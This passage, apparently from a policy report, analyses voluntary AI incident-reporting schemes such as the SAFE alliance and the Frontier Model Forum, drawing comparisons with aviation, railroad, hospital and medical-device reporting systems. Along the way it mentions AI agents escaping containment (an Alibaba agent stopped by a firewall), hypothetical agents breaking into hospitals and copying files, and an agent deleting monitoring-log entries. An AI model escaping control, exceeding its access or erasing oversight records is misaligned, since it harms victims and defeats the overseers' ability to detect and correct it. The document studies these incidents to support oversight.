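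When asked why OpenAI was absent, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that a number of big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more. He didn't say whether OpenAI was among those being vetted. Opposition to open-source AI probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's absence, since Tech.eu notes that OpenAI and Google both signed the open letter that led to the alliance and have released models whose weights anyone can download.

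Weatherford also said that Nvidia was trying to "get in front of this conversation" about new AI laws. A voluntary exchange might persuade lawmakers that a mandatory one is unnecessary, which would give companies a reason to join even if they expected to report little.

### Sharing without immunity

SAFE has no safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. Its supporters expect companies to take part anyway, because security teams already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies "want to share".

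This habit may not carry over to AI agents. A company that warns others about a criminal group's methods is usually describing what somebody else did to it, but in most of the incidents SAFE would collect, the reporting company's own agent did the damage. Hugging Face, as the victim, had little to lose by announcing the July attack. OpenAI had much more to lose, and SAFE would most need reports from companies like it. Soriano's impression also comes from talking to people about a proposal, before anyone has had to file a report.

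Accascina's own report earned him limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on his article, doubted that lawmakers or voters would offer AI companies the same deal after a summer of containment failures. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything, whereas an AI oversight body that relies on voluntary reports can't see what happens inside a developer. His example was an agent called ROME that escaped at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught it, and the team training it at first assumed this was an ordinary security incident. Alibaba's researchers mentioned the escape as an anecdote in a much longer paper, which the press didn't notice for months. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record.

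Flores is probably right about full immunity. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace for a minute has usually harmed nobody, while a company whose agent copies a hospital's files has harmed the hospital, which may want compensation. Legislators could offer narrower protection. For example, they could stop regulators from fining a company on the basis of its own prompt report, while leaving the hospital free to sue. Or they could protect only reports of near misses, where no victim would lose any rights. Either would be easier to defend to voters than full immunity, though the first would leave Company A exposed to the hospital's claim.

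Only legislation could provide a safe harbour; the alliance can't create one by redrafting its proposal. A private body can promise to keep a report confidential, and its members can promise not to use one another's reports in court, but neither promise binds a regulator or a hospital outside the alliance. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's concession that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights".

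In the first section's calculation, SAFE would not reduce the legal cost of reporting, and it would do little to reduce the cost of publicity if the 30-day report names the company. With the numbers used there, a company that expected to be named would stay silent. SAFE therefore depends on benefits that the calculation left out, such as learning from other members or satisfying customers. Banks and payment companies in the alliance might eventually refuse to buy agents from suppliers that don't report. That could influence developers more than a promise of confidentiality, but the published accounts of the draft describe no requirement that members do this.

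### Whether a report makes a lawsuit more likely

People who have worked on incident reporting disagree about whether it increases companies' legal risk. In December 2025, the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was calling for a national database of AI incidents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that such reporting could lead to litigation, which would make the policy hard to get adopted. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society said that a well-designed system lowers the risk. A company that is sued must show that it acted reasonably, and a record of reporting incidents, learning from others and making improvements would help it do so.

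*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives the fullest account of the danger. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and hoped that companies would contribute to it, but after eight years they mostly haven't. He explains that a plaintiff must prove harm to win damages, and an incident report is a written account of a harm and its causes that a court can obtain. He adds that the risk is growing, because a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial in March 2026 while roughly two thousand similar lawsuits were pending.

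Jeanmarie and McGregor may both be right, because the effect of reporting on later lawsuits depends on what the company does after it reports. Suppose Company A reports the May incident to SAFE, and its agent breaks into a second hospital in November. If the company had repaired its network filter after the first incident, its lawyers could show the court its 90-day update as proof of care. If it had changed nothing, the second hospital's lawyers could use the same documents to show that it had known about the fault for six months. In a lawsuit over the May incident itself, the traces that SAFE requires Company A to preserve would probably help the first hospital more than Company A. Neither side in the Bloomberg Government article cited a lawsuit that an incident report had started or prevented.

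McGregor recommends that companies have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This might make one company's products safer, but other companies would learn nothing from it. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have long experience of collecting information about software flaws and fewer powerful companies would object. SAFE also concentrates on security. But security incidents are hard to separate from product defects when an agent breaks into a hospital, because the hospital has a security incident and the company that built the agent has a defective product.

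### What the largest developers already share

The developers missing from SAFE have another private channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member firms exchange safety information under an agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update* lists three kinds of information they share: vulnerabilities, threats such as possible attackers and their methods, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. These capabilities include helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking offensively, and acting without human direction. Members have exchanged improved safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

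Outsiders know the categories, and the Forum says sharing has been successful, but they can't check what any firm contributed because the exchange is confidential. SAFE would be more open if it published its recommendations and its members published their 30-day reports.

The Forum's agreement also seems to be aimed at a different kind of information from incident reports. A developer could warn the others that its newest model was unusually good at escaping test environments without admitting that the model had escaped from one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) treats incident reporting as separate from information sharing and more formal. It describes information sharing with governments as voluntary and often informal, for example when a developer briefs an agency on early findings from its own tests. The brief also calls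 for clearer protections to encourage companies to share. That call is some evidence against Soriano's optimism, because the Forum's members already share information and still want more protection.

The events of July 2026 suggest that the agreement did not work as an early warning system for incidents. Anthropic, also a member, began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI had shared anything privately before then, it had not prompted that search.

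The three largest absentees are also planning a new body. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in September that the company had been discussing safety with Google and Anthropic since July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet relaying a report by The Information, says the body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies want it running by early 2027. It would be independent of government, turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical standards and work with developers before they release new models. ETV Bharat doesn't mention any plan for the body to collect incident reports. Unless the companies add that task, they will still depend on the Forum, the press and one another's public announcements to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere.

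## Aviation: reports without names or penalties

SAFE's drafters modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance on the approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots.

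### Why NASA receives the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect reports itself, starting in May 1975 (NASA, 2023). The FAA promised on its report form not to take disciplinary action over a covered incident if somebody reported it within five days.

Pilots who used that form still had to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In April 1976, eleven months after the programme began, the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no part in enforcement or accident investigation. NASA still handles the reports, and the FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity.

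### How a report loses its name

Suppose a pilot mishears a controller and climbs 1,000 feet too high, but no one is hurt. She describes the mistake on a form with an identification strip for her name and telephone numbers. Two expert analysts read every report within three to five days, according to NASA (2021). If they can't tell why she misheard the instruction, one of them can phone her.

NASA then returns the strip to her. It keeps no copy, except for reports of accidents or crimes, according to the FAA's circular on the programme. NASA says its analysts also delete the names of people and companies, and anything else that could identify them.

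Her report is therefore confidential when it arrives and anonymous soon afterwards. The analysts can ask their questions while they still have her name, and NASA later has no name to hand over if a court asks for one. Cal OES, by contrast, will know which developer sent each of its reports.

### The immunity and its limits

Two rules protect the pilot from the FAA. Under the first, the FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to discipline her. But the FAA might hear about the climb from the controller instead, so under the second rule it waives the penalty if she meets certain conditions. NASA and Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's guide, give the main ones:

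- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The violation did not involve a crime or an accident.
- The FAA has not found her guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- She filed her report within ten days, which means by 13 March.

Shackelford points out that the FAA can still find that she broke the rule. It gives up only the penalty.

The pilot has to prove that she filed on time, although NASA has kept no record of her. She can use the strip as proof, because the form reproduced by NASA (2021) has a space for a date stamp. The FAA later relaxed the ten-day limit, according to *Time to file a NASA report*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. A short limit suits pilots, who usually find out quickly that something went wrong. Anthropic would have missed such a limit, because it took about three months to discover the earliest of the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026.

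The system removes names from reports of near misses and minor violations, but it does not cover accidents or crimes. If somebody reports an accident or crime anyway, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agency with the name attached. California's anonymised yearly report, by contrast, will mainly cover events in which somebody died or was injured.

### What NASA does with the reports

When a report points to a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert to the organisation responsible. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts since 1976. In February 2026 it issued 36, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control. NASA also publishes selected de-identified reports in an online database, which users have searched more than 420,000 times since 2006, and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

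Readers get full accounts, which explain how a mistake happened far better than a count of incidents could. NASA says the reports contributed to several changes in aviation, including a 1981 rule against distracting flight crews at critical moments. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

### How many people report, and whether immunity explains it

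The number of reports has grown about twentyfold. The figures below come from slides and newsletters that NASA published between 2008 and 2026.

| Period | Reports a month, on average |
|---|---|
| The system's early days | about 400 |
| 2007 | about 3,800 |
| 2012 | over 6,000 |
| 2019 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 8,841 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |

NASA says that it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and that the total has passed 2.3 million.

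The immunity was there from the beginning, so the growth doesn't show that it works. Changes in its terms would be better evidence. In 1979 the FAA proposed to modify the programme, and opponents told a House subcommittee that removing immunity would harm safety. But the monthly charts in NASA's presentations, such as the one in NASA (2008), begin in January 1981, too late to show how pilots reacted.

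The effect of relaxing the ten-day limit in 2011 is also hard to assess. Reports rose by more than half between 2007 and 2012, but NASA had also introduced an online form in October 2007. By August 2008, half of the reports people sent directly to NASA came through that form. These were about a fifth of all reports, which implies that direct reports made up only about two fifths of the total. Airlines' safety programmes also pass reports to NASA, so part of the growth may come from those programmes rather than from pilots who wanted immunity.

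The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020 (NASA, 2021), although the FAA had not withdrawn the immunity. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so crews had fewer flights to report on. The number of reports therefore depends on the amount of activity as well as how willing people are to report problems, and the same will be true in California.

### Individuals, not companies

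ASRS protects individuals, and NASA (2013) estimated that about 1.14 million Americans might have something to report, including some 619,000 pilots and 315,000 mechanics. Pilots sent 6,113 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, and flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and others sent the rest.

NASA can publish a detailed report of a misheard clearance without exposing anyone, because it could have come from any of thousands of crews. A similarly detailed report of an escaped AI agent would be harder to anonymise, since only a handful of developers could have filed it.

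The FAA can also relieve a pilot's fear of losing her licence, because it decides whether she does. An AI company worries about customers, rivals and plaintiffs as well, and no regulator's waiver binds them. The FAA's condition of five years without a violation would also fit a company badly. Most pilots can meet it, but a company that runs many thousands of agents might not.

Pilots do not need their airline's permission to file a report. NASA can therefore learn about a confusing procedure that the airline would have preferred to keep quiet, although NASA removes the airline's name before publishing anything.

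The nearest equivalent in AI would be a neutral body that took reports from engineers and testers. California's whistleblower protections don't give them immunity for their own mistakes. Anonymity would also be harder to maintain than in aviation, because if ten people ran a test that went wrong, their manager could probably guess which of them had reported it.

### The airlines' shared data

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) is a closer comparison for AI companies because airlines themselves contribute to it. They supply data recorded by aircraft in flight and safety reports from crews and mechanics. The FAA funds the programme, but MITRE, which also runs the AI incident-sharing scheme described earlier, holds the airlines' data. According to ASIAS, MITRE keeps the data de-identified to encourage airlines to take part.

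Each airline signs a memorandum with MITRE that gives analysts access to the airline's de-identified data, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit. In return, the airline is among the first to receive the results. The NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, describes confidentiality and non-punitive reporting as founding values of the programme.

The confidentiality agreements restrict even the FAA, whose inspectors had only limited access to the data in 2013. In a later audit, summarised by HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that inspectors received some ASIAS information but still could not see national trends. An inspector who found a problem at one airline therefore couldn't use the system to check whether other airlines had it. Clayton Foushee, an FAA official, told The Washington Times (2013) that airlines would not hand over the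 information without secrecy. He was defending a system his agency paid for, but he also knew what the airlines had demanded.

Participation is nearly complete. The inspector general's office (DOT OIG, 2013) reported that the programme began in 2007 with 11 airlines and had 44 by 2013, covering 95% of scheduled and other large commercial operations. The office's later audit counted 41 airlines in September 2020, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of air carrier operations. Mark's *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* separately lists 88 business aviation operators and 12 universities as participants.

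The programme's first study examined alerts from equipment that warns crews when they are flying too close to the ground, the danger that killed everyone on TWA Flight 514. According to ASIAS's published history, the analysis led an industry and government safety team to adopt three new safety measures in 2009. A single airline might have attributed its own alerts to pilot error, but data from many airlines can show that different crews receive alerts in the same places.

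From 2010, airlines could also compare their own performance with a de-identified average. The comparison doesn't require names, because each airline already knows its own figure. An airline with twice the average rate of ground-proximity alerts knows it has a problem, even if it can't tell which competitors do better. AI developers could make the same comparison for their agents' escapes, but if one company had half of all the incidents, as in the earlier example, the average would mostly reflect that company.

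ASIAS shows that competing companies will pool sensitive safety data, but airlines have advantages that AI developers lack. Aircraft record flight data automatically, so an airline doesn't have to decide whether each event is too embarrassing to include. Airlines also can't hide a crash, so they risk little by comparison when they share data that might prevent one.

The benefit to safety is harder to establish. Foushee credited ASIAS with helping officials adopt 16 major safety initiatives by 2013. But the industry announced the best-known improvement, an 83% fall in the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation, in autumn 2007, when ASIAS was just starting and could not yet have had any effect. The later audit also found that the FAA had no robust process for deciding which analyses to do first.

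### The railroads that stayed out

American railroads have had their own version of ASRS, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), since 2007, but most have declined to use it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the industry's regulator, runs the programme. It chose NASA to receive the reports because NASA has no interest in enforcement, according to FRA's *About C3RS*.

A railroad worker who has exceeded a speed limit, for example, reports it to NASA, usually within three working days. NASA removes the identifying details, destroys the original and sends the redacted report to the railroad's review team of managers, union representatives and FRA inspectors. The team looks for the cause and recommends a remedy. If the report qualifies, neither the railroad nor the FRA punishes the worker. The FRA generally gives the railroad the same protection, so C3RS offers companies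 something close to a safe harbour.

However, workers can use the system only if their employer has signed an agreement with the FRA. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) that 23 of nearly 800 railroads were taking part as of August 2022. Those 23 employed about 23% of eligible workers. None of the seven largest freight railroads took part. The GAO asked 14 railroads outside the programme why they had not joined, and some gave more than one reason.

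| Reason | Railroads | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They had their own reporting systems | 10, including all seven of the largest | A second system would duplicate the work |
| They objected to the protection from discipline | 6 | Workers might report a mistake just to escape punishment |
| The information arrived too late | 5 | NASA waits at least 30 days before passing on a report, to protect the worker |
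| They doubted that reports would stay confidential | 5 | On a small railroad, colleagues might guess who wrote a report |

GAO did not choose these railroads as a representative sample, but every one of the largest companies gave the first reason. Their internal systems might find hazards just as well, and faster, but the FRA noted that railroads don't share what they learn from these systems. Likewise, the airline with the near miss in 1974 had told only its own pilots.

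One of the largest railroads also objected to having an FRA inspector on the review team, because what the inspector heard there might influence later inspections. Having NASA receive the reports didn't resolve this objection, since the FRA still saw the de-identified reports and everyone on the team knew which railroad they were about.

The railroads Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific took part in the original trial but did not continue. One former participant said its number of close calls did not seem to be falling. Two small freight railroads were withdrawing in September 2022 after changes in management.

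Those that stayed often received reports with little detail. One review team got a report that read, in full, "I was speeding." Over one year, NASA tried to phone the sender for more detail about 73% of reports, and 60% of those attempts succeeded. Reports could also be rare, and one small railroad had received only one in about three years.

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic chemicals. Vantuono reported in *AAR* that by 2 March all seven of the largest freight railroads had agreed to join C3RS, a federal safety hotline. Norfolk Southern then enrolled about 1,000 workers in a trial (USDOT, 2024), and BNSF enrolled about 650 dispatchers (Transport Topics, *BNSF Signs On to Federal Safety Hotline for Some Workers*, 2024). These workers made up less than 2% of the large railroads' workforce of more than 100,000. Fortune (2024) reported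 that the major railroads had held back because they wanted to be able to discipline workers who used the hotline.

By September 2025 none had fully joined (PropertyCasualty360, 2025), and a federal working group meant to encourage railroads to join had disbanded, according to *Freight Railroads Don’t Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds*. PropertyCasualty360 also mentioned studies that found the programme reduced accidents at participating railroads by about 20%. That figure may overstate the programme's effect, because railroads chose whether to take part, and those that joined may already have been working harder on safety.

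FRA's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a trial for engineers and conductors at three terminals of one large railroad. The workers doubted that their reports would stay confidential or that the railroad would spare them discipline. Some may have expected the scheme to disappear after a year, as the railroad's earlier safety initiatives had. The three review teams also failed to share their lessons. One team corrected outdated terminology only at its own terminal, although its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem.

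The evaluation doesn't name the railroad, but a reader can make a good guess from the government's own press releases. Only two of the largest railroads were known to be running trials. BNSF had enrolled dispatchers, while Norfolk Southern's trial was a joint project with the union that represents engineers.

### Anonymity, immunity or a neutral recipient

ASRS offers all three protections at once, so its millions of reports don't show how much each one encourages reporting. An AI agency that removed names but didn't offer the other two protections might get far fewer reports than NASA does.

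The history of aviation helps a little to separate the effects of immunity and a neutral recipient. For eleven months in 1975 and 1976, the FAA offered immunity without a neutral recipient. It then brought in NASA to receive the reports, which suggests that immunity alone had not won enough trust. A count of the reports the FAA received in those months would be much better evidence.

The experience of air traffic controllers, however, suggests that people will report to an organisation with power over them if its promise not to punish them is credible. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In the controllers' programme, committees within the FAA's own air traffic organisation review the reports. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this programme received 7,826 reports in 2011, when the United States had about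 14,300 controllers.

Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. Pilots aren't blamed for these collisions, so they have little reason to hide them. This suggests that fear of punishment keeps many other events from being reported, but no comparable estimate exists for pilots' own mistakes. For individuals, protection from punishment probably matters more than either of the other two, with a neutral recipient making the promise of protection easier to believe.

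ASIAS also offers airlines de-identified data, a trusted party to hold it and a promise not to punish, so no airline has had to choose between these protections. C3RS offered railroads much the same combination, yet the largest ones stayed out. They had their own systems, and several did not want to give up control over discipline. Few of the reasons they gave concerned bad publicity. Removing a company's name can make it less afraid to report, but it doesn't give a company that is content with its own system a reason to join.

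## Hospitals and medical devices: protected reports and hidden ones

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals a legal protection that neither California's AI law nor the SAFE draft offers AI companies. A hospital can send outside experts a frank account of a mistake, and an injured patient's lawyer generally can't obtain it. The Act addresses legal liability, which anonymity alone does not remove.

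*Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), cites estimates that medical errors in American hospitals kill more than 200,000 people a year. Congress wanted hospitals to learn from one another's errors, but hospitals feared that anything they wrote down would help someone sue them.

### How a report reaches the national database

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug because two vials look alike. The hospital records the overdose in the patient's medical record, as it would have without the Act. It also writes a separate analysis of how the mistake happened and sends it to a patient safety organisation (PSO), an outside body it has chosen. The PSO may be a consulting firm or another health care provider, but not a regulator or a health insurer.

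| Step | What happens | Who can identify the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hospital | Staff analyse the overdose and report it to the PSO | The hospital |
| 2. PSO | Experts look for causes, compare the case with others and advise the hospital | The PSO |
| 3. Privacy centre | If the PSO passes the report on, a government contractor removes identifying details | The contractor |
| 4. National database | The database pools the report with those from other PSOs | Nobody, if step 3 worked |
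| 5. Publication | The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes totals and trends | Nobody, if step 3 worked |

Unlike Cal OES, neither AHRQ, which runs the programme, nor the rest of the health department ever learns who sent a report. AHRQ also publishes a figure only when it has enough data to keep the sources confidential, according to its *NPSD Data Reporting Tools*.

The legal protection covers the analysis but not the underlying facts. With limited exceptions, a court can't order the hospital or the PSO to hand over the analysis, and nobody can get it through a freedom of information request. The patient's medical record, bills and discharge papers aren't protected, so the patient's lawyer can still use them to prove the overdose without seeing the hospital's own explanation of it.

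Legislators could make the same distinction for AI. If Company A's agent copied files from a hospital's server, a court could obtain the agent's logs but not the engineers' analysis of why the network filter failed. The hospital could still sue, but the engineers would have less reason to leave things out of their analysis.

### Why hospitals joined or stayed out

In 2018, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) surveyed a random sample of general hospitals, and 474 answered. About 59% worked with a Patient Safety Organization (PSO). Of these, 83% said the legal protections were a very important reason for doing so, but more said the same of improving patient safety (94%) and learning from the PSO's analysis (87%).

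The hospitals that stayed out gave these reasons, and could give more than one.

| Reason for not working with a PSO | Share of non-participating hospitals |
|---|---|
| It duplicates other patient safety efforts | 97% |
| Workload | 87% |
| It duplicates the hospital's internal efforts | 82% |
| It duplicates federal or state reporting | About 80% |
| Uncertainty about the legal protections | Nearly 75% |
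| Too little value | About 67% |
| Unfamiliarity with the programme | 61% |

The largest freight railroads had also said they already had their own systems. Unlike the railroads, most of these hospitals also doubted a protection that Congress had written into law.

They had some reason to. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court ruled that the Act protected a pharmacy's incident reports. The Kentucky Supreme Court decided in 2014 that the Act did not protect reports a provider had written to comply with state law, and Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The US Supreme Court declined to review either decision. The health department issued guidance in 2016, but more than half of the hospitals working with PSOs still found it hard to interpret.

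Congress could create the same confusion for AI. If it protected developers' analyses and courts followed Kentucky's reasoning, the protection would cover only the additional analysis that a developer volunteered, not the report that SB 53 requires it to send to Cal OES.

Florida is close to a test of whether legal protection makes organisations report. One patient safety organisation (PSO) told HHS OIG that some hospitals there did not report safety information because they were unsure the protection would hold. This is one organisation's account, but it describes what hospitals did, while most evidence on the subject records what nurses or doctors think. A comparison of the number of reports Florida hospitals made before and after the 2017 ruling would be much more convincing.

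HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that the uncertainty remained. Some hospitals still refused to work with a PSO because they feared a court would let plaintiffs see their analyses. Hospitals also said that state inspectors had asked for protected material while acting for the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

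Experts at a patient advocacy group had the opposite worry, and told HHS OIG that hospitals may be misusing the protection to avoid answering for substandard care, for example by reporting an event to a PSO only to keep the patient's family from learning of it. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens. AI developers would face the same temptation, which legislators could reduce by protecting reports only if the developer tells the victim what happened.

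### What hospitals learned from their PSOs

Of the hospitals working with a PSO in 2018, 97% found it valuable and 80% said its feedback had helped prevent future events. One hospital said its PSO had warned members about a malfunctioning medical device, which allowed the hospital to find the device and fix the problem. Nobody independently checked the hospitals' assessments, but they suggest that confidential reporting can work within a group whose members trust the recipient.

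Some of the most popular exchanges have been "safe tables", private meetings held by PSOs where staff from several hospitals discuss errors and possible solutions without written reports. One PSO said its membership had quadrupled since it started holding them, because hospitals that hesitate to submit a report will still talk. AI developers might also find meetings easier to accept than written reports. But a discussion leaves no record to count in a database, and a developer that missed the meeting might never hear about the fault.

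### Few reports reached the national database

The Act's larger aim was national learning, but the results have been poor. AHRQ had expected to start receiving data by February 2011. The privacy centre was ready in 2012 but had still released nothing to the national database five years later. AHRQ told HHS OIG that removing identifying details had made the data less useful. The public website opened in June 2019, fourteen years after Congress passed the Act.

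Medical reports should have been easy to anonymise, because there were about 3,400 general hospitals that a report could have come from, compared with a handful of frontier AI developers.

Most patient safety organizations (PSOs) never sent the database anything. Only 3 to 13 contributed each year from 2010 to 2022, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cannot require the others to contribute. In 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General found that three PSOs had supplied 87% of the records.

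Part of the problem was that the database accepts reports only in AHRQ's standard format, which 31 of the 74 PSOs that answered the 2018 survey couldn't supply. The format also fitted many events badly. One PSO put as many as 80% of the events it received under "other", a category that gives almost no information about what happened. AHRQ has since tried to recover some of the lost information by analysing the free text in a random sample of 57,234 "other" reports, according to its *NPSD Data Spotlights*.

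Distrust also played a part, because hospitals feared that AHRQ would share their reports with the Medicare agency, which could then penalise them, even though AHRQ could not see their names. They had trusted a PSO with the same information under their names because they had chosen it and it could not punish them. Removing names therefore did not overcome their doubts about who received the data. In *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, HHS OIG told AHRQ to explain its safeguards better, and the report's page records that AHRQ had done so by March 2026.

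With so few contributors, the yearly totals rose and fell for reasons that may have had nothing to do with patient safety. AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbooks* give these figures for reports submitted:

| Year | Reports submitted |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 318,773 |
| 2021 | 481,300 |
| 2022 | 59,565 |

AHRQ warns in its *Data Submissions Dashboard* that nobody can use the database to calculate how often safety problems occur, so the eightfold fall in reports in a single year shown in the table does not mean that hospitals became safer. HHS OIG gives a higher figure for 2022, 200,110, without explaining the difference, but even that would mean a fall of more than half. One PSO told the inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 reports a year.

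California's count of AI incidents could swing in the same way if a developer with many incidents switched to a federal reporting route.

By the end of 2025, the national database had grown to more than 3.7 million records, according to AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards*. The 2026 chartbook draws on about 3.1 million reports from ten years, or roughly 309,000 a year. Pennsylvania's state system alone received 326,672 reports in 2025, according to the Patient Safety Authority (2026), the state agency responsible for it.

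Even a full database would miss many events. HHS OIG found that hospitals' own systems had failed to capture 49% of the harm its reviewers identified. TechTarget attributed this mainly to how hospitals define a harm event, since one hospital may report an event that another would not count. Staff said that their systems should have caught only 8% of the missed events. A promise of anonymity would have done little to get the rest reported, because staff did not regard them as reportable. The same problem arises whenever a law leaves AI companies to decide which incidents qualify.

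A legal duty to report does not fill the gap either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* raised concerns that hospitals do not consistently follow federal and state reporting rules. CSET examined health care in making its case for hybrid reporting of AI incidents, and concluded that relying on voluntary reports had led to missing incidents and data that could not be compared.

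HHS OIG has suggested a "federated" system, in which each hospital would run the same search on its own records and send in only the result. AHRQ has said it lacks the money to link its database to other federal ones in this way. AI developers could use a similar system. If one discovered that an agent had deleted entries from a monitoring log, a central body could ask the others to search their records for the same behaviour and report how often they found it, without handing over transcripts. But outsiders would have to rely on each company's search, and Anthropic's first search of its own records in 2026 missed an incident.

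### Whether anonymity brings in more reports

Hospitals have tested anonymous reporting more often than most industries, but they usually changed several things at once. Unal and Intepeler (2020), in *Medical error reporting software program development*, compared two years of an anonymous web-based system in one hospital's paediatric units with the previous year's written system. The reporting rate for medication errors rose by 234%. However, the new system was also electronic, and the researchers had visited every unit to introduce it, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from anonymity.

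Reporting can grow just as fast after a new system is in place. In *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*, Okafor, Doshi and colleagues (2015) report that doctors and other clinicians at a two-site emergency department filed 81 reports in 2009, the first year of a password-protected web tool, and 561 in 2012. Reports rose from 0.07% to 0.44% of patient visits. Staff had the tool throughout, although its designers kept refining it, so much of the growth probably came from people getting used to reporting.

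Studies that ask clinicians what they want have a similar weakness. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review of research on medical devices, describes a survey in which 75% of Australian anaesthetists agreed that a list of measures would improve reporting. The list included anonymity and legal protection, but also feedback, role models and clear guidelines. The review also covers two regional Australian hospitals where reporting rose significantly after managers introduced training, more ways to report and better feedback. Feedback appears in these accounts at least as often as anonymity, which is consistent with what the hospitals in the 2018 survey said they valued about PSOs.

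Some advocates of anonymous systems are more certain. *Duke Surgery Patient Safety*, which presents free software for anonymous reports from surgical staff, attributes "grave underreporting" to mandatory systems that record names, because these let managers blame individuals. This may be true of surgeons and nurses but not of companies.

An experiment in Wisconsin is more useful for understanding what organisations do when they are publicly named. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes how researchers compared three sets of hospitals. They published a report on the first set that ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications, put copies in the local newspaper and attracted wide press coverage. Managers in the second set received their report privately, and managers in the third received no report.

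The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other sets, including the one whose managers received the information privately. This counts against relying on confidential comparisons alone, such as the de-identified averages that American airlines receive. But the researchers measured efforts to improve, not willingness to report, and a hospital that works harder after its failures become public may still prefer to conceal later ones.

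How officials use reports may matter too. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) note in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that government regulators in England use hospitals' incident reports to assess their safety. A hospital with many reports may be dangerous, or its staff may be more candid. If regulators can't tell which, the candid hospital has a reason to report less, even if the public never sees its name.

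### The device reports that surgeons could not see

Manufacturers must report medical device malfunctions and injuries, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no trouble collecting reports. The problem was that it kept some of them out of public view. The FDA normally puts device reports in a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of trouble. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, it let some manufacturers send private spreadsheets every quarter instead, as Medical Device Network described.

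The programme ran for about two decades. MedTech Dive reported that manufacturers filed more than six million reports under it between 1997 and June 2019, and that the FDA granted 108 exemptions from ordinary reporting, but Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database* dates the archive from 1999. Manufacturers still had to report deaths in MAUDE, but not serious injuries.

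The FDA wanted to reduce paperwork and keep duplicate reports from overwhelming its staff. An official told Kaiser Health News that the programme was for problems already well known. The FDA and the manufacturers knew about these problems, but the surgeons using the devices may not have.

Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue during an operation, and a patient may bleed heavily or develop a serious infection if one misfires. The FDA added staplers to the programme in January 2001, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events*. Kaiser Health News found that in 2016 the public database showed fewer than 100 stapler injuries, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports.

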